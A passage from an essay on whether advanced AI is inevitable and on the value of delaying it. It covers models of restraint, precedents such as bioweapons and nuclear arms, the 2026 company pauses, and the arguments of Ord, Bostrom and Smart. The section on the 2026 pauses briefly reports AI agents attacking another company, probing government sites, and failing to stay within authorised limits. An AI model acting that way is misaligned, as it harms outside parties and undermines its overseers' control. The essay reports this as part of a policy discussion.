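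Falling costs have the opposite effect. Suppose cheaper computing doubles the number of groups able to try every ten years, while laws and social pressure halve each group's rate every five. The total rate then halves every ten years, as in the fourth row of the table. If the number of able groups doubled every five years instead, the two effects would cancel out and AI would eventually arrive. To prevent AI, restraint must therefore reduce each group's rate faster than falling costs increase the number of groups. A treaty could limit the large data centres that today's leading systems need, which are hard to hide, but it would have to become stricter as engineers learned to get the same results from less hardware.

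The rate might also fall even if nobody holds back. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite an estimate by economists that research productivity halves about every 13 years because each advance takes more effort than the last. If that were true of AI and nobody increased spending to compensate, a single developer starting at a rate of 10% a year would have a 15% chance of never succeeding. So far, AI companies have increased their spending by more than enough to compensate.

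Real developers copy each other's methods, so they are not independent in the way the model assumes. The last one might slow down once four rivals had stopped publishing, or speed up by hiring their engineers and buying their chips. AI research also builds on itself, so each developer's chances probably rise from year to year. The percentages are therefore unreliable as forecasts. But the difference between reducing the number of developers and driving their combined effort towards zero doesn't depend on the numbers chosen.

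### Technologies people have held back from

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people restrain technology more often than claims of inevitability suggest. Her examples include human cloning, genetic engineering and nuclear power. AI Impacts, a research group she co-founded, has since looked for technologies that people have not pursued despite strong incentives.

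Such cases count against determinism only if somebody badly wanted the technology. The scarcity of steam-powered cars, for example, isn't evidence of restraint, because few people want them. It also matters whether people avoided building the technology entirely or only limited how many others built it.

#### Human cloning and edited babies

Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced in 2018 that it had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Many countries forbid making a cloned baby, and nobody has produced a verified one. Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that a cloned child would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

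Human cloning is probably a weak test of whether people can prevent a technology. Some people do want clones, as the trade in cloned dogs and polo horses shows, but infertile couples have other ways to have children, and no army or company would lose much by waiting. Cloning does show that moral disgust can stop people from using a technology in many countries at once, without much enforcement, when little is at stake commercially.

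Restraint on editing human embryos broke down once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No rush of imitators followed. Demand was again modest, since couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos instead. One violation in many years would count as success for a technology that is dangerous only when widespread, but as failure for one that can do irreversible harm the first time somebody builds it, as some people fear of advanced AI.

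#### Biological weapons

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and governments agreed in 1972 on a treaty banning such weapons. American generals gave up little, because germs are hard to aim and the country already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system that could have detected the expansion.

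This is one of the worst precedents for an AI ban, because a great power that wanted the technology kept working on it for about two decades while publicly renouncing it. Compliance with an AI treaty might be easier to check if large data centres remain necessary, but the treaty's members would need the right to inspect them.

#### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Nuclear power is a better example of people giving up something valuable. American utilities started building almost no new reactors between the late 1970s and the 2010s, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. High costs explain part of the American decline, though safety rules and public opposition contributed to those costs. France came to get most of its electricity from reactors. A rich country can evidently give up a useful technology when it has substitutes, but these decisions did not stop other countries from using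 nuclear power.

The history of nuclear weapons supports determinism most strongly when it comes to first invention. The Americans started their bomb project partly because they feared that Germany would get there first. They finished it after Germany had surrendered, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

The later history of nuclear weapons is more encouraging for advocates of restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. Dozens of others have the money and skill to build them, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections, threats and American promises of protection all helped. In terms of the model, governments kept the number of developers small but never brought it to zero. The same result with AI would delay it considerably but not prevent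 it.

#### Infecting volunteers

One case AI Impacts has examined is the vaccine challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. During the covid pandemic, every month of delay led to many deaths and cost a great deal of money. Yet regulators and companies did not use challenge trials to test the first vaccines, mainly because of ethical objections.

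Forgoing challenge trials meant giving up a quick and enormous benefit, a kind of restraint that Barnett and colleagues say people cannot sustain. But ordinary trials were a good substitute, because so many people were already catching the disease that results came within months. Challenge trials also offered no country a lasting advantage over another. The case shows that institutions can resist very large economic incentives, but not that they can resist pressure to compete with a rival.

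None of these precedents is a case in which people completely prevented the first use of a technology despite high demand, strong rivalry and no close substitute. This supports the determinists, but only weakly, because such technologies are rare and people have seldom made a serious joint effort to prevent one.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can pause some of their own work. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its AI agents had attacked another company. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

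In September OpenAI paused training again and promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). The company also cancelled the planned October public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

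These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody directs AI development. A company with enormous sums at stake chose to give up time and a product. But each pause was temporary or conditional, and covered only one company's work. In the model, the mean wait would rise by only about two months if one of the five developers stopped for a year, because the other four would carry on, and by twelve months if all five stopped. Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026).

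In a similar case, leading biologists called in 1974 for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules, and the research went ahead. The pause affected how the technology developed and had a slight effect on its timing, but the biologists never meant to prevent the technology.

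In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI promised to match it. The other two measures, which would slow the industry down, depend on rivals agreeing.

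One would expect this from Dafoe's mechanism, and also from Anthropic's decision in February to drop its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed a model of its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

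Governments could change the incentives, but the American government has declined to. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on very advanced AI, which Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Neither limits development, but they give the two governments somewhere to negotiate a limit if they come to want one. The nuclear treaties of the Cold War also began with talks between rivals who were still building weapons.

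So far, the events of 2026 are evidence that developers can delay AI. They don't show whether governments could prevent it, because no government with a leading AI industry has tried.

### Does believing it make it so?

The sociologist Robert Merton, who counted multiple discoveries, also described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. Jedlička recalls Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

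Fisher and Severini think something similar may be happening with AI. They trace the idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines offered such large gains that people would stop at nothing to build them first. A company or government that believes this about its rivals has a reason to race even if it would prefer that nobody did. Fisher and Severini write that if AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

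Whether belief has this power depends on what the competitors want. Suppose a company values a world in which everyone holds back at 3, joining the race at 2 whatever its rivals do, and being the only one to hold back at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above two-thirds. With four equally likely to hold back and deciding independently, it would need to be more than 90% confident in each. A little pessimism about the others is therefore enough to start a race that none of them wanted, though credible inspections might prevent it.

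If the company instead valued being the only one to build AI at 4, it would do better by racing whatever its rivals did, so its beliefs about them would make no difference. Barnett and colleagues describe a situation like this. Grace argues that this picture may be wrong, because if advanced AI would probably kill everyone, including its builders, winning the race is worth nothing. Much of the disagreement about whether restraint is possible is therefore about how dangerous developers believe AI to be.

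Customers can ruin a bank just by acting on the fear that it will fail, but alchemists could not turn lead into gold by believing it was possible. Similarly, expecting AI brings in money and talent, but these help only if the machines are possible.

#### In the Senate

Lawmakers with the power to regulate AI have heard, and sometimes repeated, the claim that it is inevitable. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Many of the witnesses came from technology companies. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen".

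Leach argues that this assumption excuses legislators from considering limits. She also finds a tension in the industry's case, since witnesses presented AI as unstoppable and yet fragile enough for heavy regulation to hold it back. Both claims can be true if AI can't be stopped worldwide but one country could regulate its own companies out of the lead. Dally appeared to have this in mind when he spoke of preserving America's lead. But anyone who argues this way has accepted that regulation can slow developers down, and the remaining question is whether other countries would agree to regulate as well.

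Her study does not show that the witnesses changed anyone's mind. Blumenthal may have doubted that a pause would happen because he knew how Congress works. The companies did later pause some of their own work, though for weeks at a time and without a law requiring it.

#### In the companies' own essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two 2024 essays by heads of AI companies, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett argues that, despite their different styles, both essays present AI's arrival as the next step in human progress instead of the result of decisions by particular firms and investors. Altman moves from the Stone Age through agriculture and industry to an "Intelligence Age", as if the series was always going to continue. He sums up decades of disputed and expensive research as "deep learning worked".

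The reading fits Altman better than Amodei. In the passage of his that Barkett relies on most, Amodei says that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could speed this up. This hedged claim is about the direction of politics and leaves open whether anyone could stop AI. Two years later, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. Barkett also says that he is analysing how the essays work as texts, and that he has no evidence about how readers took them.

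#### Among governments and critics

Governments talk like this too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes earlier research which found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. That research suggested a "lock-in" effect, in which governments that have invested and made promises feel bound to continue. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves argue that enthusiasts for AI, people who fear it will cause human extinction and critics of its present harms all treat its path as predetermined.

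That last claim goes too far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, says it wants an international effort to halt or strictly control AI development. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms, says that people can refuse harmful systems. Both positions assume that people can change what happens.

#### Interests and truth

University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) reports that Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling, who study technology policy, argue that it suits those who hold power over technology when its course looks predetermined. Drago makes the same point about Mechanize. He argues that talented engineers are scarce, and that some who dislike the idea of replacing all human workers might join the company if they thought it would happen anyway. He adds that people who truly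 believed their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it. But people may also recruit to hasten something they think is bound to happen, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want automation to come sooner.

The critics' evidence about who benefits from calling AI inevitable is a good reason to examine the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Whether governments could stop AI depends on how badly rivals want it, how fast its costs fall and whether compliance with an agreement could be verified. However, a developer who persuades rivals and legislators that nobody can stop AI makes it less likely that anyone will try.

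## What is the difference between shaping an outcome and changing its timing?

If companies and governments can delay advanced AI but not prevent it, how much their choices about it matter depends on what else a delay changes. A timing influence affects when something happens without changing what happens. For example, an engineer who finishes a bridge a year late changes when people can first cross it. A shaping influence has a lasting effect on what happens, whatever its date, as when an engineer's use of weak steel affects whether the bridge falls down.

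### The value of arriving sooner

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height at time *t*, written *v*(*t*), is the value humanity achieves per year at that moment. If the present is time 0 and humanity's future ends at time *T*, its total value is the area under the curve:

*V* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *v*(*t*) d*t*.

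Ord leaves open what counts as value. A classical utilitarian would count happiness minus suffering, while others might include knowledge, equality or the survival of species. But he assumes that value can meaningfully be added up across years, and he gives a year in the far future the same weight as this one. His framework does not cover rights or absolute moral rules.

Suppose that progress of every kind comes forward by a short interval *d*, such as a year. Ord calls this an advancement. To find what it is worth, divide the original future into A, its first *d* years, and B, all the rest. After the advancement, humanity skips A and starts on B at once. If the end date stays where it was, humanity finishes B with *d* years to spare and spends them on an extra stretch, C. The change in value is

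(B + C) − (A + B) = C − A ≈ *d* × (*v*(*T*) − *v*(0)).

The last step works because the curve hardly changes height over a short interval, so each stretch is roughly a rectangle. Advancing progress by a year replaces a year like the present with an extra year like humanity's last. The length of the future does not appear in the formula, so advancing a billion-year future is worth no more than advancing a million-year one that ends at the same height.

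The end date would stay fixed if something outside human control set it, such as the death of the Sun. But humanity might instead destroy itself with a technology that it invents, and faster progress would then bring that date forward too. In that case there is no C, and the change is

B − (A + B) = −A ≈ −*d* × *v*(0).

If advancing progress by a year also brings humanity's end forward by a year, humanity goes through all the same later stages but loses a year like the present. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that this possibility weakens the usual case for progress, because we know very little about whether progress also hastens the end. Delaying progress by a year gives humanity another year like this one. If the end date is fixed, humanity loses a year like its final one in exchange, but if the end is also delayed by a year, it loses nothing.

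Ord adds, however, that each year at the present stage may carry some risk of catastrophe, for instance from nuclear war. If arriving sooner means skipping a year of that risk, an advancement could be good even when the end date moves.

### Speed-ups, gains and enhancements

Ord describes three other simple changes to the curve. A speed-up compresses it, so that humanity permanently does in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every moment, as saving a species from extinction might. An enhancement multiplies its height, as better values might if they guided humanity from then on.

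The table compares them for a hypothetical future that lasts a million years. In this future, humanity achieves 1 unit of value a year now, 80 a year on average and 100 a year at the end, so the whole future is worth 80 million units. In the formulas, *v̄* is the average value per year.

| Change | Effect with a fixed end date | Example | Result, end date fixed | Result, end comes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
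| Advancement by *d* | *d* × (*v*(*T*) − *v*(0)) | One year | +99 | −1 |
| Speed-up by a factor *g* | (*v*(*T*) − *v̄*) × (1 − 1/*g*) × *T* | 1% faster | +198,000 | −792,000 |
| Gain of *a* | *a* × *T* | 1 unit a year | +1,000,000 | Does not apply |
| Enhancement by a factor *k* | (*k* − 1) × *v̄* × *T* | 1% better | +800,000 | Does not apply |

Some of the four examples are harder to bring about than others, so the table does not show where effort would do the most good. But advancements are not easy either. Ord suggests that advancing everything by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive.

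He also warns that many apparent speed-ups, gains and enhancements are really advancements. The first people to farm, for example, probably only made farming start earlier, since others took it up independently. A scientist likewise only brings a discovery forward if someone else would have made it later.

The difference between shaping an outcome and changing its timing affects how much credit or blame an AI developer deserves. If advanced AI would emerge in nearly every rerun of modern history, the company that builds it first is responsible for its existence only during the years before another company would have built it. The first company might be responsible for much more if its system differed from the one its rival would have built and the difference lasted.

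Changes are most likely to last when nobody can undo them. Extinction is the clearest case, which is why Ord thinks reducing extinction risk passes the test more easily than most attempts to improve the future. If there is a 20% risk of extinction soon, cutting it to 19% raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. That multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.0125, just as a 1.25% enhancement would.

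### Trajectory changes and contingency

The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) argued in his doctoral thesis that what matters most is the general path our descendants' development takes over millions of years or more. His example of an ordinary good deed is curing a child's blindness. The child benefits directly, and also grows up to be more productive and helps other people, who help others in turn. These effects might make the whole economy develop slightly sooner.

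According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Speeding up development*, Beckstead distinguished three main types of benefit: immediate ones such as the child's sight, faster development, and trajectory changes, which alter the path of development. He counted preventing existential catastrophe as a trajectory change. An existential catastrophe is either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Some later writers use "trajectory change" more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes*, for example, uses it only for lasting improvements made in ways other than preventing existential catastrophe.

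MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to estimate how much of a lasting benefit someone can claim. They consider some feature of the world and an event that helps to bring it about. Significance is the feature's average value per year, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how much of it depends on the event. If the feature is worth the same amount each year, then

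value added = significance × persistence × contingency.

Suppose a diplomat founds an international court that does 5 units of good a year for 1,000 years. If nobody else would have founded it, its contingency is 100% and the diplomat has added 5,000 units. If others would have founded the same court ten years later, and it would have closed on the same date, the diplomat is responsible for only ten of the 1,000 years, so contingency falls to 1% and the value added falls to 50 units. Only the contingency differs between the two cases, since the court is equally useful and lasts equally long in both.

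The calculation is more complicated when value varies over time. Suppose a feature would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It would have been present in the middle two anyway, and an event makes it present in the first and last as well, which adds 9 units. MacAskill and his colleagues' main definition of significance is the average value over the added periods, here 4.5 units, so significance as well as contingency depends on what would have happened without the event. Under their alternative definition, significance is the average over all four periods, 3.75 units, and only contingency depends on what would have happened otherwise.

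For AI, contingency depends on which feature one considers. The existence of advanced AI might have very low contingency, because several companies are close to one another in developing it. But which government controls it, or what aims it has, might still be highly contingent.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how much humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If the average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. Bostrom put the loss at about 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives for each second of delay. He thought the loss might be 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second if computers could run human minds.

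Bostrom concluded that a small increase in the chance of settlement is worth far more than an earlier date, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nobody could plausibly change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

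Suppose that a good future begins when advanced AI arrives safely, has the same value every year and ends a million years from now. Suppose also that the years before AI are worth almost nothing by comparison. A ten-year delay then removes ten good years. Cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth 1% of a million years, or 10,000 good years. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000.

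The loss from the delay would be even smaller, at five good years, if the years before AI were half as good as those after it, and there would be no loss if they were equally good. But the same arithmetic counts against any delay that raises the risk by more than a tiny amount.

The argument assumes that the future would be good on balance, and that people who might never exist count as much as people alive now. Many philosophers reject the second assumption. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, also from 2013, Beckstead accepts that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but denies that this is a reason to focus only on existential risk. Other actions could also affect that potential, such as improving the values or institutions that a surviving civilisation ends up with.

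### When a delay changes the outcome

Delaying AI would affect timing alone only if everything relevant were delayed by the same amount, as when a concert starts half an hour late with the same players and audience. But during a pause in training AI systems, chip factories would keep running, safety researchers would keep working, and voters would replace some politicians, so training would resume under different conditions.

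A delay might change who builds advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people, Bostrom (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. If a pause exempted national security, work might move from civilian companies to armed forces, which would probably be more secretive and more interested in weapons. But a delay could also give more careful developers time to catch up with a reckless leader.

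The order in which technologies arrive may matter even more. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The principle is compatible with his completion conjecture, which leaves room for people to change the order in which capabilities arrive.

Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and a complete defence against it in year 30, and that each year between them carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is

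1 − e<sup>−0.01 × 20</sup> ≈ 18%.

If both technologies arrive ten years later, the gap between them is still twenty years and the chance of a permanent loss is still 18%. If only the dangerous one arrives ten years later, the gap shrinks to ten years and the chance falls to about 10%. Changing when one technology arrives can therefore shape the whole future.

It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. A program that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Methods that get AI systems to follow instructions make them safer in some ways, but also more useful to customers, which attracts investment and speeds up the field.

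#### A delay that helps

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, declined to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety evidence from its American distributor. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States. The delay prevented harm because decisive evidence arrived in the meantime and the regulator was free to act on it.

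Bostrom thinks a pause in AI would be most useful after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it fully. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year and diminishing returns after that.

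A developer with a lead over its rivals could use part of that lead for such a pause without anyone else's agreement. The pause would end when a rival caught up, so it would be unlikely to become permanent. But Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months.

#### A delay that harms

Foresters who put out every small fire allow dead wood to build up, so the fire they eventually fail to stop may be much larger. A badly designed pause could have a similar effect on AI. Suppose governments ban large training runs for six years but don't restrict chipmakers, and the cost of computing halves every two years. When the ban ends, developers can buy eight times as much computing power for the same money.

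Because of the ban, they might make the whole increase at once instead of in stages, and everyone would lose the chance to learn from each generation of systems. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. Better algorithms could build up in the same way, since people can work on them without large training runs.

The size of the overhang is uncertain. Chipmakers might improve their products more slowly if they could not sell them for training. Governments could also restrict chips or gradually raise the permitted size of training runs. The pause would still do harm if safety research made little progress during it, perhaps because researchers lacked advanced systems to study.

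### The people who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 620 million over a ten-year delay. Advanced AI would not save all of them and might save none, but if it quickly led to cures for ageing and most diseases, many people alive today would miss those cures because of the delay. Although this loss is small compared with a million-year future, the people who die would lose everything.

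Bostrom's 2026 paper takes their side of the question. It asks what would be best for people who already exist and sets aside future generations. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it now raises life expectancy compared with never building it whenever

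(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This threshold applies to a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it, and leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. It also relies on average life expectancy, which can rise even if almost everyone dies. If 97% of people died at once and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, two more than now. Bostrom partly accounts for this in later versions of the model, in which each extra year matters less to someone who already has many.

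He also adds the option of waiting. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the risk of catastrophe if launch happens today, and suppose safety research reduces that risk at a continuous rate *r*. People die at a rate *m*<sub>0</sub> of 1/40 a year before launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is then

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

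or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. Rearranging it shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). The starting risk affects how long that takes, but not the level of risk at which to launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
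| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, while people die in the meantime, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in this version of the model still carries an alarming 19% chance of killing everyone.

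Counting future generations makes the best wait much longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits. In a model of this kind, ordinary deaths do not count against waiting, because humanity survives them. If those other risks come to a hypothetical 0.1% a year and safety research again cuts the danger from AI by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when that danger has fallen to about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years instead of nine. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept higher risks.

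In Bostrom's further adjustments, caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting longer, and so does aversion to risk. Expecting life after superintelligence to be much better favours going sooner, as does giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old, ill or poor. Existing people therefore have conflicting interests. Someone with a terminal illness who won't live another two years needs an earlier launch than a healthy child, who can wait twenty years for a safer one.

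Bostrom summarises his practical suggestion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from haste than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

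Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside because the paper was already long. The paper therefore estimates only what people now alive would lose by waiting, and a complete judgement would also have to include everyone who might live later.

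### What people could still choose

People can't change when an eclipse happens, but they can protect their eyes when they watch it. Similarly, even if advanced AI were certain to arrive in a particular year, people could use the time before then to fund safety research, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and decide who would have the authority to deploy such a system. If the date could also change, they could try to delay AI until those preparations were complete.

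Other choices would come afterwards. In *Better Futures*, the research organisation Forethought distinguishes keeping options open from steering towards a particular future. Its suggestions for keeping options open include preventing anyone from using advanced AI to establish an autocracy, slowing the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and making commitments that expire on a set date. For example, a twenty-year agreement on who may use resources in space would let people reconsider once they understood the stakes better, while a permanent one might bind their descendants for millions of years.

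Steering includes deciding how to govern the development of superintelligence, what values to give AI systems and whether to grant them rights. These choices matter only if what AI will be like is not yet settled when people make them. If AI systems would end up with the same aims however they were developed, their date of arrival would have little lasting effect, except on the people who died before it.

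## If AI is a developmental outcome, will it be benign?

Smart expects machine intelligence to have much the same character wherever it arises, and expects that character to be good. In his 2021 essay, he wrote that postbiological life would probably be more ethical, more empathic and more self-restrained "than biological life could ever be". He holds this belief strongly but admits there is little scientific evidence for or against it.

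He gives three main reasons to expect AI to be benign. Developing systems grow more stable as they mature, the networks that survive grow more cooperative, and people have become less violent over the centuries. If machines continue these trends, they should treat others better than we do.

*Evolution to Autonomy* describes 150 years of argument about whether evolution has a moral direction. Social Darwinists thought the strong ought to survive at the expense of the weak, while idealists such as Peter Kropotkin and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw evolution leading to cooperation or cosmic love. Both sides appealed to the same history of life, which is therefore unlikely to settle the question on its own.

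### The pregnancy analogy

Smart's main example of growing stability is the fall in pregnancy losses from 40% to 0.1%. Evo Devo Universe attributes this fall to the increasingly complex networks that form in the foetus.

But embryos are robust because of their ancestry. Genes that often wrecked development tended to disappear along with the embryos that carried them. Smart accepts this reasoning for instincts, which he says formed over many earlier life cycles under selection. In an essay on living with AI, Smart (2026) also writes that developmental processes become robust "whenever they are under selection", and presents this as a reason for comfort.

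Humanity is going through the transition to AI for the first time. There were no earlier Earths among which selection could favor those that handled it better. In this respect the transition is more like the first flight of a new type of aircraft than like a pregnancy. Smart can draw on a history of selection only from his cosmology, in which earlier universes passed on what had worked.

The falling loss rate may also reflect survivorship bias, as a reader of the 2021 essay objected. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 of 1,000 embryos have a defect that gives them a 90% chance of dying each week, and the other 600 have a constant 0.1% chance.

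| Week | Embryos at the start | Lost during the week | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 361 | 36% |
| 2 | 639 | 37 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 603 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 599 | 1 | 0.2% |

The loss rate falls by more than 99% in three weeks as the defective embryos die, although each embryo's own risk never changes.

Smart replied that he was describing a survival curve, which gives the odds of surviving from a given age onwards, and that those odds do improve. He added that many defects do not stop an embryo from developing, and he was still inclined to give the stabilising networks more weight than the early deaths. Both effects are probably at work. Geneticists find the wrong number of chromosomes in roughly half of early miscarriages, which supports the reader's view. But a newborn can also fight off infections that would kill a younger foetus, as Smart's view would suggest.

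If growing networks protect a civilisation, each stage should be safer than the last. If early losses explain the pattern instead, our survival so far shows only that we lacked the weaknesses that earlier dangers would have exposed. Humanity has survived famines, plagues and several decades with nuclear weapons, but none of these tested whether it can live alongside machines more capable than itself.

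Stability doesn't increase indefinitely, either. The risk of stillbirth rises again when a pregnancy runs past its due date, which is one reason doctors offer to induce labour. Smart himself says that old organisms become too rigid and then fail, and he thinks the Roman Empire did the same. Anyone who compares civilisation to an organism therefore needs a way to tell whether civilisation is approaching birth or old age.

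### Common across planets, safe on this one

Evo Devo Universe asks what has protected the growth of complexity from catastrophe. One possibility is that the universe runs so many trials in parallel that some succeed. Another is that each transition creates networks that make the next one safer.

These possibilities are very different for anyone living on one of the planets. If each of *N* planets independently has a chance *p* of getting through the transition to AI safely, then

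P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each of 1,000 planets has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996%, but the inhabitants of any particular planet still have a 99% chance of disaster. Similarly, frogs continue to exist even though a frog may lay more than a thousand eggs and only a few become adults.

Smart's own account allows for failures. He distinguishes universal convergences, which appear in every system at a given level of complexity, from majority convergences, which appear in most but not all. He thinks ethics includes both kinds, and that most convergences are majority ones. If benign AI is a majority convergence, some civilisations will develop AI that is not benign. Ours could be one of them, and what we do may affect whether it is.

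### Has goodness grown with complexity?

Smart cites Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and Rutger Bregman's *Humankind* as evidence that societies have increasingly restrained violence. He thinks this is because a largely hidden network of ethics and empathy holds civilisations together and strengthens as they grow more complex.

The evidence that violence has declined is strongest for murder. Historians estimate that murder rates in western Europe fell from dozens per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one today. The evidence is weaker for war. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb have argued that the largest wars are so rare and so deadly that several decades without one are little evidence about the long-run trend. Smart's reader asked whether cruelty had merely become subtler, for instance as imposed inequality.

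Smart defended the trend but conceded that it has "more humps" than Pinker portrayed. He cited Bregman's argument that life was much less violent before the age of empires. If Bregman is right, violence increased as societies became larger and more complex. That would count against the claim that goodness increases with complexity, though Smart could reply that the trend holds only over longer periods.

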